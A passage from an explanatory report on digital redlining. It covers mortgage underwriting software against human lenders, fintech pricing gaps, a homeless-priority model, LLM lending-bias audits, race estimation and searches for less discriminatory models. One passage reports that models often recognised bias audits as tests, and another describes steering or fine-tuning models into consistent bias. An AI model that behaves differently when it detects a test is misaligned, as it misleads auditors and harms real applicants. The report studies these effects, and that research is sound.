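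Minneapolis has provided one of the few direct tests of whether landlords fall back on impressions when screening is restricted. From June 2020, larger landlords had to either follow the city's screening criteria or set their own and assess each applicant individually. The city's criteria bar landlords from refusing people for a low credit score alone or for most older convictions and evictions. Smaller landlords had to comply from December. For *The Effect of Renter Protection Policies on Rental Discrimination* (2022), the economists Gorzig and Rho sent landlords fictitious email inquiries before and after the ordinance took effect, using names that suggested different racial and ethnic backgrounds. Discrimination against people with African American and Somali American names increased afterward.

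This supports the landlords' prediction, but the timing makes the result hard to interpret. The ordinance took effect during the pandemic and a week after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and either event could have changed how landlords responded to those names. The experiment also measured only replies to a first email, so it couldn't detect whether people with an old eviction or a low score, whom landlords used to reject after a background check, were now more likely to get a lease. The ordinance may have helped them while making it harder for other Black renters to get a viewing.

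Cities can also restrict the discretion that landlords fall back on. Seattle requires landlords to publish their criteria and offer the apartment to the first applicant who meets them, a rule that Washington's Supreme Court upheld in 2019. The rule gives landlords less room to act on an applicant's name or the impression they make. But it favors people who can apply quickly, and landlords can still require a high credit score.

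## Are automated decisions fairer than human ones?

The four views rest partly on different values, but they also differ on three questions of fact: whether automated decisions are fairer than human ones, whether a lender can narrow a gap between groups without losing accuracy, and whether advertising and screening systems change where people live.

Policy views on digital redlining depend partly on whether automated decisions are fairer than human ones. People who would outlaw only intentional discrimination expect a race-blind formula to treat applicants more equally than a loan officer would. Those who would keep scores out of housing decisions assume that landlords judge applicants at least as fairly as the scores do. Testing either assumption requires data on applicants judged by both a person and a machine, and such data are rare. Mortgage lending comes closest to providing them, because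 software makes a recommendation on most applications and a human underwriter can then overrule it.

### What the software recommends and what lenders decide

In August 2021 The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, published an analysis of more than two million applications for conventional home loans. After controlling for 17 factors, including income and debts, it found that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants, and 40 percent more likely to reject Latino applicants. The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The Markup couldn't include them because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removes them from the public mortgage data to protect borrowers' privacy.

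*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential data available to economists in the Federal Reserve System. The data cover nearly nine million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 and include each applicant's credit score and the recommendation from the automated underwriting program, usually one run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA. These programs are not allowed to use race or neighborhood.

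| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in denial rates | Hispanic–white gap |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Those with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Those also alike in credit score, debts, down payment, income, lender and other details | 2 points | 1 point |

Lenders refused about 8 percent of white applicants, so a gap of 2 percentage points means they refused similar Black applicants about 25 percent more often. With the same refusal rate for white applicants, The Markup's figure of 80 percent would mean a gap of more than 6 percentage points. Credit scores probably explain much of the difference between the two analyses, since Black applicants' scores were over 40 points lower on average.

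Neither the top row nor the bottom row fully measures unfairness. The 9 points include differences in applicants' finances that the lender didn't cause. The 2 points exclude those differences, but also exclude anything unfair in the credit score itself. Blattner and Nelson found that scores are less accurate for minority applicants. If a lender refuses a reliable borrower because of an inaccurate score, that refusal doesn't add to the 2 points. The industry was right that The Markup's figure can't be used to measure how much lenders discriminate, but controlling for credit scores doesn't correct any unfairness in them.

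If lenders had followed every recommendation from the software, they would have refused fewer people in each group, but the overall Black–white gap would have stayed at about 9 points.

Human lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants than white applicants with the same software recommendation, whether or not the software had approved them. That might be prejudice, or the underwriters might have seen problems in the files that the economists couldn't, such as low savings or poorly documented income.

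Bhutta and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. The software approved Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than white applicants who looked identical in the economists' data. Since race isn't one of its inputs, the difference must have come from other risks. Hispanic and Asian applicants faced almost no such difference.

The economists also compared the 100 largest lenders. Those that were strict with white applicants had larger unexplained gaps, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. Strict rules on savings or paperwork would produce this pattern if they excluded more minority applicants. But the pattern doesn't rule out bias, because strict lenders also examine files more closely, which gives their staff more chances to treat people differently. At least ten of the 100 lenders had unexplained gaps of 4 points or more.

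In the early 1990s, before automated underwriting was common, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found an unexplained gap of about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline since then mainly to better compliance with fair lending laws rather than to software. Lenders have also faced lawsuits, and Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026) examined legal actions from 1991 to 2023 in *Enforcing Fair Lending*. After settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, lenders refused significantly fewer Black applicants, and there were signs of a similar change at other lenders in the same cities.

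Some direct evidence suggests that automated underwriting makes lending fairer. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports racial gaps in access to loans even among similar borrowers who dealt with the same loan officer, but smaller gaps where lenders used the software. This is only a correlation, and lenders that rely on the software may differ in other ways.

### Interest rates

A lender can also treat people worse by charging them more. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared the interest rates of traditional lenders with those of "fintech" lenders, which take applications online and automate most of the process.

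Their method relies on the guarantee that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac give on the loans they buy. The two companies bear the losses if a borrower defaults and charge the lender a fee based mainly on the borrower's credit score and down payment. If two borrowers have the same score and down payment, a difference in their interest rates is therefore hard to justify as a charge for risk.

Black and Latino borrowers paid more than others who posed the same risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about the same at fintech and traditional lenders. The gap was smaller at fintech lenders on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

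An earlier version of the study was more favorable to automation. In it, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found none in fintech lenders' approvals. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable applicants.

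These approval results are less reliable than the interest rate results. Bhutta and colleagues point out that Bartlett and colleagues' estimates of denial gaps do not account for applicants' credit scores. When Bhutta and colleagues included the scores, they found no clear evidence that unexplained denials were less common at fintech lenders.

The size of the interest rate gap is also in dispute. The 2019 version put it at 7.9 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, on loans to buy a home. That adds about $9 a month to payments on a $200,000 loan at 4 percent. Bhutta and colleagues found only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers in 2018 and 2019, or $1 to $2 a month. The two studies cover different years and adjust for different things. Borrowers can also pay "discount points" upfront to get a lower rate, so comparing rates alone may make this choice look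 like unequal treatment.

Price gaps can persist under automation because they don't require anyone to be prejudiced. Pricing software can learn that people in some areas compare fewer offers, and charge them more. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* fits this explanation, reporting that cost differences were close to zero overall but slightly larger with automated underwriting. Automation may therefore do more to equalize approvals than prices.

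### A predictive model in place of a questionnaire

Automation can also replace an older form of scoring instead of a person's judgment. In August 2020 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire it had used to decide which homeless people to help first. Staff had filled out this common questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, in an interview that took about 45 minutes and included questions about drug use and mental health. The new Allegheny Housing Assessment instead uses county records. Its three models predict whether a person will go to jail, enter a hospital for a behavioral health problem, or visit an emergency room at least four times in the next year. A high score moves someone up the list, whereas a high predicted risk in lending counts against the applicant.

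Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults before and after the change. Black clients had scored lower than white clients on the questionnaire, 7.5 against 8.4 on average, but scored slightly higher on the new tool, 7.1 against 6.6 on a different scale. The gap in who got help hardly changed:

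| Share enrolled in a housing program | Black clients | White clients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tool | 14.5% | 17.6% | 0.82 |
| After the new tool | 19.5% | 23.3% | 0.84 |

The main reason seems to be how the county handled people it had too little data on. Staff asked them a shorter set of questions and used whichever score was higher, so the extra interview could raise a person's priority but never lower it. White clients were about twice as likely to have this interview (24.5 percent, compared with 11.8 percent of Black clients), partly because the county had less data on white clients. Among people who had the interview, 30.0 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients got into a program. Among everyone else, the rates work out to about 21 percent for white clients and 20 percent for Black clients.

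Eligibility rules also contributed to the racial gap. White clients were more often disabled or chronically homeless, which can give a person priority regardless of the score. After Cheng and colleagues controlled for such differences, the gap among people who had the extra interview was no longer statistically significant, although that group included only 399 assessments.

Having little data on file usually counts against a credit applicant, but in Allegheny County it led to a second assessment that could only help. The system's handling of missing data affected who got help at least as much as its model did.

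The study has some weaknesses. The county switched tools during the pandemic, which itself changed the programs and the people who needed them. People count as enrolled once a provider takes them on, even if they don't have a home yet. One of the researchers led the tool's development, and the county could comment on the article before publication but not block it. The result is easier to believe, though, because it isn't especially favorable to the tool.

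### Language models as underwriters

Credit scoring removed the applicant's name from consideration, but large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, bring it back because they read whatever is in the file. Lenders don't normally use these models to calculate credit risk, because conventional models usually do it better, but they have begun using them to assist loan officers. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on realistic questions about mortgage applications. The best commercial model scored 80.8 percent on a measure that penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones. The models were also biased when judging whether applicants with non-English names were foreign.

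The best-known experiment on race used models that are now several generations old. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, with six copies of each, one for every combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

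GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for the Black applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 35 basis points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were wider for applicants with low credit scores. For a Black borrower with a score of 654 and a loan of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. All eight models in the experiment suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and most recommended approving them less often.

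Race seldom appears so openly in a real file. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the racial labels with names that most people associate with Black or white Americans, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest rates.

Adding a sentence that told the model to "use no bias" in its decision eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the interest rate gap. A lender could add such a sentence at almost no cost, but it would have to recheck the effect whenever it changed the model or the rest of the instructions.

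Two comparisons suggest that language models were less fair than human lenders when told an applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to Freddie Mac's records. After they adjusted for credit risk, neither the lenders nor a language model that wasn't told the borrowers' race charged Black borrowers more, but the model charged them more when told their race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compared five models with an earlier study of human lending, which had found a racial gap of 13.1 basis points before adjusting for applicants' finances. Three of the models produced a gap at least that large when given only basic information.

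Newer models mostly don't show this pattern. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered lending, hiring and medical triage, and the applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Ratings slightly favored Black names, but by too little to rule out chance.

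A later experiment, *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), stated the applicant's race outright and found a gap in the opposite direction. It asked 18 models to rate loan and rental applications from 0 to 100. With identical finances, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants for a loan and 1.62 points higher for an apartment. All 18 models rated Black applicants higher for the apartment, and 14 did so for the loan, though Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower for the loan.

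Small differences in ratings can still matter if a landlord applies a cut-off. In the apartment ratings, white men without a degree averaged 86.6 and Black women with a degree averaged 90.2. A landlord who required 88 would, on these averages, turn down the men and accept the women, even though their incomes, credit scores and rental histories were the same. A model is not race-blind if it favors or penalizes Black applicants because of their race.

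*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that hiring research has found a similar reversal between older and newer models. Developers' efforts to train out bias may explain the reversal, but none of these experiments tested the cause.

Models that treat applicants equally in a test may not do so in use, partly because they can often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same application under several names and asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of bias or fairness 89 percent of the time. The researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test. They still found no significant gap between names, but their lending results were too imprecise to rule out a small one.

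A model's decisions can show no racial gap even if the model still represents race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave three freely available models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, and found no gap in approvals. They then measured how the models' internal calculations differed between Black and white names. When they amplified that difference and added it back partway through the calculation, nearly all the decisions they were testing flipped, though mostly in only one direction. They could also make a model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its billions of parameters.

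The researchers multiplied the signal by as much as 40, so the flipped decisions don't show how the models would treat real applicants. The retraining result is more worrying in practice, because a bank might well retrain a model on its own past loans, and the model could then start using information that hadn't affected its decisions before.

A model's explanation may not reveal bias either. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,500 loan applications, changing one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones. In one pair, the stated reason for the refusal was the applicant's debts, while the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Religion was rarely given as a reason. The racial effects that Arcuschin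 and colleagues found in loan decisions also favored minority applicants. A law that requires lenders to explain refusals would not catch this kind of bias if they passed on the model's explanation.

### People who never reach a decision

Studies of denials count only people who complete an application. Suppose 100 equally qualified people in each of two groups want a mortgage. In group A 90 apply, in group B only 70 apply, and the lender approves 90 percent of applicants from each group. The denial rates are equal, but 81 people in group A get a loan and only 63 in group B do, or 78 percent as many. Switching from human to automated decisions would not help the people who never applied.

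There are good reasons to think that some people are discouraged from applying for credit. In a 2019 national survey cited by Bhutta and colleagues, Black and Hispanic people were two to three times as likely as white people to fear that a lender would refuse them credit. Many lenders also check a person's credit score and stated income before a formal application, and people who do badly may give up. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that lenders discouraged minority borrowers more than others at this stage.

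People also drop out after applying. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) uses 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 to study four ways an application can end without a loan: the applicant leaves it incomplete, withdraws it, is refused, or turns down an approved loan. Most comparisons of human and automated decisions cover only refusals.

Loan officers can affect outcomes by helping some customers more than others. Bhutta and colleagues found that minority borrowers who got mortgages received worse service on measures such as whether the loan closed on time. Lenders also often attributed otherwise unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Applying online prevents loan officers from helping some customers less, but it also means that no one calls to ask for a missing pay stub.

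Bhutta and colleagues also had to leave out applicants without a valid credit score, although the choice between a formula and a person may matter most for them. For example, someone who has always paid in cash might persuade a sympathetic underwriter or face a prejudiced one.

Researchers have almost no data for comparing automated and human decisions in rental housing. Landlords don't have to report whom they refuse, so there is no equivalent of the mortgage data.

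## Can a gap be narrowed without losing accuracy?

A lender can retrain a model and run the new version on the same applicants, but it can't find out whom a different loan officer would have approved. The last step of the disparate impact test depends on comparing models this way, because a company can lose a case if another model would have served it as well with a smaller gap. Supporters of the test tend to think such models are common, while many lenders expect that narrowing the gap will make predictions less accurate.

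### Estimating race from a name and an address

Lenders must measure a racial gap before they can narrow it, but outside the mortgage market they usually have no record of applicants' race. The standard solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. Many said the industry had settled on BISG, partly because the CFPB described the method in a 2014 paper.

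BISG starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is

(0.4 × 6) / (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2) = 2.4 / 3.6 = 67%

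If a person has an estimated two-thirds chance of being Black and a one-third chance of being white, the lender can count them as two-thirds Black and one-third white. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), a law firm's report on an online lender, uses this weighting. Other analysts sort people into groups, counting someone as Black only if the estimated chance reaches a minimum, such as 80 percent.

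Either approach can mismeasure the gap. Suppose 1,000 applicants come from a neighborhood where each has an 80 percent chance of being Black and a 20 percent chance of being white, and another 1,000 come from a neighborhood where the chances are reversed. These estimates are correct on average. In the first case below, the lender approves 50 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants in both neighborhoods. In the second, it ignores race but approves 50 percent of all applicants in the mostly Black neighborhood and 80 percent in the mostly white one.

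| What approval depends on | True adverse impact ratio | Ratio with weighting | Ratio with sorting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Neighborhood | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Weighting hides most of the gap in the first case because it can't distinguish between Black and white applicants who live in the same place. A lender that investigates only ratios below 0.8 would miss outright discrimination. Sorting understates the gap in the first case and overstates it in the second.

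The method is also too unreliable for some groups, and Relman Colfax did not use it to test for gaps affecting American Indian or multiracial applicants. Black and colleagues report that lenders mostly test credit models for gaps by race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics. One engineer said lenders had little interest in doing more because regulators seemed satisfied.

### Why equally accurate models approve different people

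Two good models will make the same decision about most applicants and differ on the borderline ones. Suppose there are 200 borderline applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and half of those in each group would repay. One model approves 80 people from group A and 20 from group B. Another approves 50 from each. If neither model can predict which of these applicants will repay, each approves 100 people, half of whom default, and refuses 50 people who would have repaid. The models are equally accurate, but the second approves 30 more people from group B.

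Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that a lender's final model may depend on something as arbitrary as the random number that starts training. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one exists "in nearly all cases".

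Laufer and colleagues worked out when narrowing the gap must make a lender less accurate. In the earlier lending example, 840 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay, as would 750 of 1,000 in group B. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly these people, leaving a gap of 9 percentage points. Closing it with the least loss to the lender would mean refusing 90 good payers in group A, or 5.7 percent of all 1,590 good payers.

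Laufer and colleagues measure a lender's performance as the share of good payers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, with a weight for how costly defaults are. With a weight of 1, perfect foresight scores 1 and the best possible lender with no gap scores 0.943. The lender in the example approved 1,170 of the good payers and 130 of the 410 defaulters, so it scores

1,170 / 1,590 − 130 / 410 = 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42

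A lender that scores below 0.943 could in theory close the gap entirely without losing accuracy. Real lenders are far from predicting repayment perfectly, so they can't argue that different default rates alone make a trade-off inevitable. But the calculation assumes knowledge of who will repay. It doesn't show that a model could pick out the right people from the data a lender has, and Laufer and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

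### A search, step by step

A search for a less discriminatory alternative begins by defining the model's purpose, since an alternative has to do the same job. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, half from each of two groups, and wants to lend to the 1,000 most likely to repay. With its current model, 80 of those 1,000 default. The lender will consider any model with no more than 84 defaults, which is its accuracy floor. It should set this limit before it sees any alternative models, or it could choose a limit that excludes a model it doesn't want.

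The lender then trains as many candidate models as it can afford. It can remove or replace inputs, adjust the training settings, or slightly change the outcome being predicted, for example from a payment 30 days late to one 90 days late. Most published searches don't change the predicted outcome, although a badly chosen one can cause much of a gap, as the eviction filings example showed. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a cheaper "horizontal" search, which compares different types of model instead of many versions of one.

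Suppose three candidates stand out:

| Model | Defaults | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 600 | 400 | 0.67 |
| X: leaves out recent moves | 80 | 585 | 415 | 0.71 |
| Y: adds rent records, new settings | 82 | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| Z: trained mainly to equalize approvals | 95 | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |

The lender can plot each model's defaults against its ratio and discard any model that another equals on one measure and beats on the other. It would discard the current model because X has the same number of defaults and a smaller gap. Z has too many defaults, so Y is the best choice. If the lender had allowed no more than 80 defaults, it would have chosen X and kept most of the gap. The limit on defaults can therefore matter more than how thoroughly the lender searches for alternatives.

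Finally, the lender tests Y on applicants whose data it did not use in the search. Some of Y's good result was probably luck, because the lender picked Y for that result. If Y's ratio among the new applicants is 0.79 and it has two more defaults than the current model, most of the improvement was real. If Y fails, the lender needs another set of applicants to test its next choice, because it has already used this set to rule out Y.

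A real search has to consider more than two groups. Relman Colfax would reject an alternative that created a substantial new gap for another group, or that predicted one group's risk much less accurately. The firm ignores gaps with a ratio of 0.90 or more, so a small loss for one group doesn't have to block a large gain for another. In its example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

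### What searches have found

The lender in the example can't be sure that it didn't miss a better model. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) introduces an exact search for linear models, which add up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does. The program looks for the weights that give the smallest gap without refusing a larger share of good payers or approving a larger share of defaulters than the current model does. It either finds an alternative that narrows the gap or proves that no linear model with those inputs can do so under these conditions.

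The researchers ran 18 tests on three public datasets, covering home equity credit, German loans and income. The tests compared men with women, or people with little credit history with everyone else. None compared racial groups. The gap was the difference between the two groups in the share of good payers who were refused, or the equivalent measure for income. In all 18 tests the program found a model with a smaller gap on the data it searched, and in 14 it proved that no linear model could do better.

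When the researchers tried the alternatives on new data, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 tests. In one test on the home equity data, the gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points during the search and from 10.2 to 2.3 points on the new data.

Accuracy held up less well on the new data, where only two of the 18 alternatives kept both error rates at or below the original model's. Six more missed by about a percentage point or less. The worst results came from the German data, which had only about 200 people in its search sample. One alternative there approved 62 percent of people who would default, up from 34 percent under the original model. It also refused fewer good payers, so a stricter threshold might have corrected part of the problem. These results are good evidence that gaps can shrink on new data, but weak evidence that they can do so without losing accuracy.

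Laufer and colleagues explain why results on known data prove little. A rule could approve exactly the past applicants who are known to have repaid, and every applicant since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap on the new ones, but it would be useless for deciding whom to approve next. Lenders can guard against such rules by holding back some data for testing. In a lawsuit, there may be no data that neither side has seen, so a judge would have to decide whether an alternative is reasonably likely to work on future applicants. A simple model would usually be more credible than a complicated one fitted to the same records.

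Hindsight creates another difficulty. Suppose two models look the same before launch and the lender picks one at random. A year later, the lender learns from its records that the other model would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think courts should judge the lender's past conduct by what it could have known before launch. The newer data is more useful for deciding which model the lender should use from now on.

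Even a crude search can narrow the gap. Laufer and colleagues retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the same data and picked the version with the smallest gap on separate records. On average, more attempts led to a smaller gap on unseen data, with no loss of accuracy. They also proved that finding the smallest possible gap can take an impractical amount of computing, but that a lender with full information about its applicants could get close to it efficiently.

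The benefit of each extra attempt soon falls. If the gaps of retrained models follow a bell curve with an average of 20 points and a standard deviation of 2, the smallest gap will average about 16.9 points among 10 models, 15.0 among 100 and 13.5 among 1,000. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives a rule for when a company can stop searching and show that it has searched enough. Such a rule could be useful in New Jersey, where landlords and mortgage lenders must show that no better alternative exists.

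### Four ways to shrink a gap

Lenders most often try to shrink a gap by dropping proxies. Most of the people who described their methods to Black and colleagues relied on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. This can work on a short scorecard, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, the others usually substitute for the one removed. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer works.

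A second approach trains the model with race included, then scores everyone using the same average value for race. In the earlier scorecard, adding race cut the penalty for each recent move from 2.2 points to 1, and the lender can keep that lower penalty. If the groups are equal in size, everyone gets 3 points for race, half of the 6-point difference in risk between the groups. The penalty for moving is then right, but the model overstates group A's risk by 3 points and understates group B's by 3.

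The lender can also penalize the gap during training. An ordinary model minimizes its prediction errors, while this one minimizes errors plus the gap multiplied by a weight, which the lender has to choose because mathematics doesn't determine the right one. The weight can change which of the earlier candidates is best. The gaps in approval rates are 20 points for the current model, 17 for X, 10 for Y and 4 for Z. If a point of gap counts as much as half a default, Y has the lowest total, at 82 + 5 = 87. If it counts as much as three defaults, Z has the lowest total, at 95 + 12 = 107.

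Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most direct method, because the lender can reach any ratio without retraining a model. However, it is also the clearest case of disparate treatment.

| Method | Uses race in training | Uses race to decide on an applicant | Legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping proxies | No, only to check results | No | Least |
| Training with race, then averaging it out | Yes | No | Disputed |
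| Penalizing the gap | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Separate thresholds | No, only to set thresholds | Yes | Greatest, as disparate treatment |

Legal scholars disagree about the two methods in the middle. Fagan cites one who thinks some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination, and others who think they need the same justification as affirmative action or may be intentional discrimination. Even a search that drops proxies uses estimates of race to choose the winner, so people who object to racial balancing may object to that too.

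Lenders have mostly avoided the disputed methods. Many also keep racial data away from the people who build their models, which makes problems harder to fix. One engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed its test, the builders learned only that they had to change it, not what was wrong. At another institution, builders could check a candidate model with an automatic tool that hid applicants' race. The institution limited how often they could use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times might work out the applicants' race.

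### The Upstart monitoring

The most detailed public account of a search at a working lender concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price loans for banks and investors. Its model considers applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center complained that using education could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. The three agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, test the model and publish reports.

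Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment that made colleges with mostly minority students equal to the others on average. Relman Colfax found no single input that seemed to act as a proxy for race, though it couldn't rule out that a combination of inputs did. It also found an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, which was enough under its method to justify looking for an alternative.

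The search results appear in the firm's third report, from Relman Colfax (2022). The firm tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and focused on two alternatives:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
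| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The error points are on Upstart's own scale, which covers default and early repayment. The profit estimates may exaggerate the losses because they were calculated as if Upstart's existing model were right about every borrower, which it was not. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

Relman Colfax decided how much extra error was acceptable by looking at how uncertain the existing model's accuracy was. Upstart's tests of the model on different portions of its data gave varying results. Based on five portions, there was a 68 percent chance that the average error in a new test would be within 10 points of the reported figure. Relman Colfax reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within the same range would serve it equally well. Model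 2 was within that range, but Model 4 was not.

An experiment with loans from a later period gave this reasoning some support. One alternative had an error 8.9 points higher on loans from the original period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five portions. But the alternative may have been helped by the firm's use of later data, including loans from 2019, to decide which inputs to remove.

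Upstart updated its model before the firm had finished, so it never adopted Model 2. It accepted nearly all the firm's other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger for a search. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) describes an impasse over how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. Upstart argued that the firm's proposal would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models".

The two sides used different statistical tests. For example, the existing model's errors on five portions of data might be 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an alternative's might be 85, 94, 105, 116 and 125.

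- Relman Colfax's method looks at the existing model's average, which is 100 with a standard error of about 7. The alternative's average of 105 is between 93 and 107, so it is acceptable.
- Upstart's method compares the models portion by portion. The alternative is worse every time, by an average of 5 points with a standard error of only 0.3, so it is unacceptable.

Upstart's method is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, because it tests both models on the same easy and hard cases. It doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business, which is what Relman Colfax wanted to know. The firm's range is a poor guide to that too, because it shrinks as the lender does more testing. With 15 portions instead of five, the firm calculated a range of about 5 points instead of 10, although a bad loan costs the same either way. Setting the tolerance in money would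 make more sense. On that basis, Model 2 is less clear-cut than the firm suggests, since many companies would care about losing 3.6 percent of their profit.

Relman Colfax has a strong reply to Upstart's stricter standard. Upstart trained its model to maximize one measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on that measure. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory model, and its searches risk becoming "window-dressing". Relman Colfax adds that some trade-off is common in its experience, which is less optimistic than the research on multiplicity.

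Upstart proposed its own method, adversarial debiasing, which it promotes in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. During training, a second model detects gaps in the first model's results, and its feedback is used to reduce them, which is a form of penalizing the gap. Upstart told the monitor, Relman Colfax, that the method could achieve substantial improvements, but Relman Colfax did not check this. To limit costs, Upstart planned to use the method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, rather than whenever it fell below 0.90.

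### How much loss lenders accept

No court or regulator has set a figure for acceptable loss of accuracy, so lenders choose their own. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common standards. Some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model's accuracy, some accept one within the current model's margin of error, and others accept one less accurate than the current model but better than an earlier version. Each standard would give the lender in the three-model example a different set of candidates.

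Black and colleagues found even more variation in how much performance lenders would give up. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one within 1 to 2 percent of the best performance. At others, the model builders rejected any measurable loss. One vendor had heard them argue that a change of 0.000001 in the area under the curve was meaningful. Another vendor asked why lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent over time before they retrain it, but won't accept the same loss to reduce a gap. This is probably the best argument against a very strict performance floor, because lenders' own retraining practices show how much loss they tolerate.

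Executives usually make the final choice and can reject an alternative that compliance staff recommend. Most of those interviewed said that regular examination by regulators, much more than the risk of a lawsuit, led lenders to search for alternatives. A lawyer at one institution said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Black and colleagues did their interviews before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026, so lenders may now have less reason to search.

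## Do advertising and screening systems change where people live?

A lender can narrow a gap only among people who apply, and people rarely apply for a home or loan they have never heard of. Advertising platforms and chatbots now influence which homes people hear about, and tenant scores influence which landlords accept them. Critics say these systems show or offer different homes to people of different races and make cities more segregated. These two claims need separate evidence, because a system can treat groups very differently without changing how segregated a city is.

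### Measuring segregation

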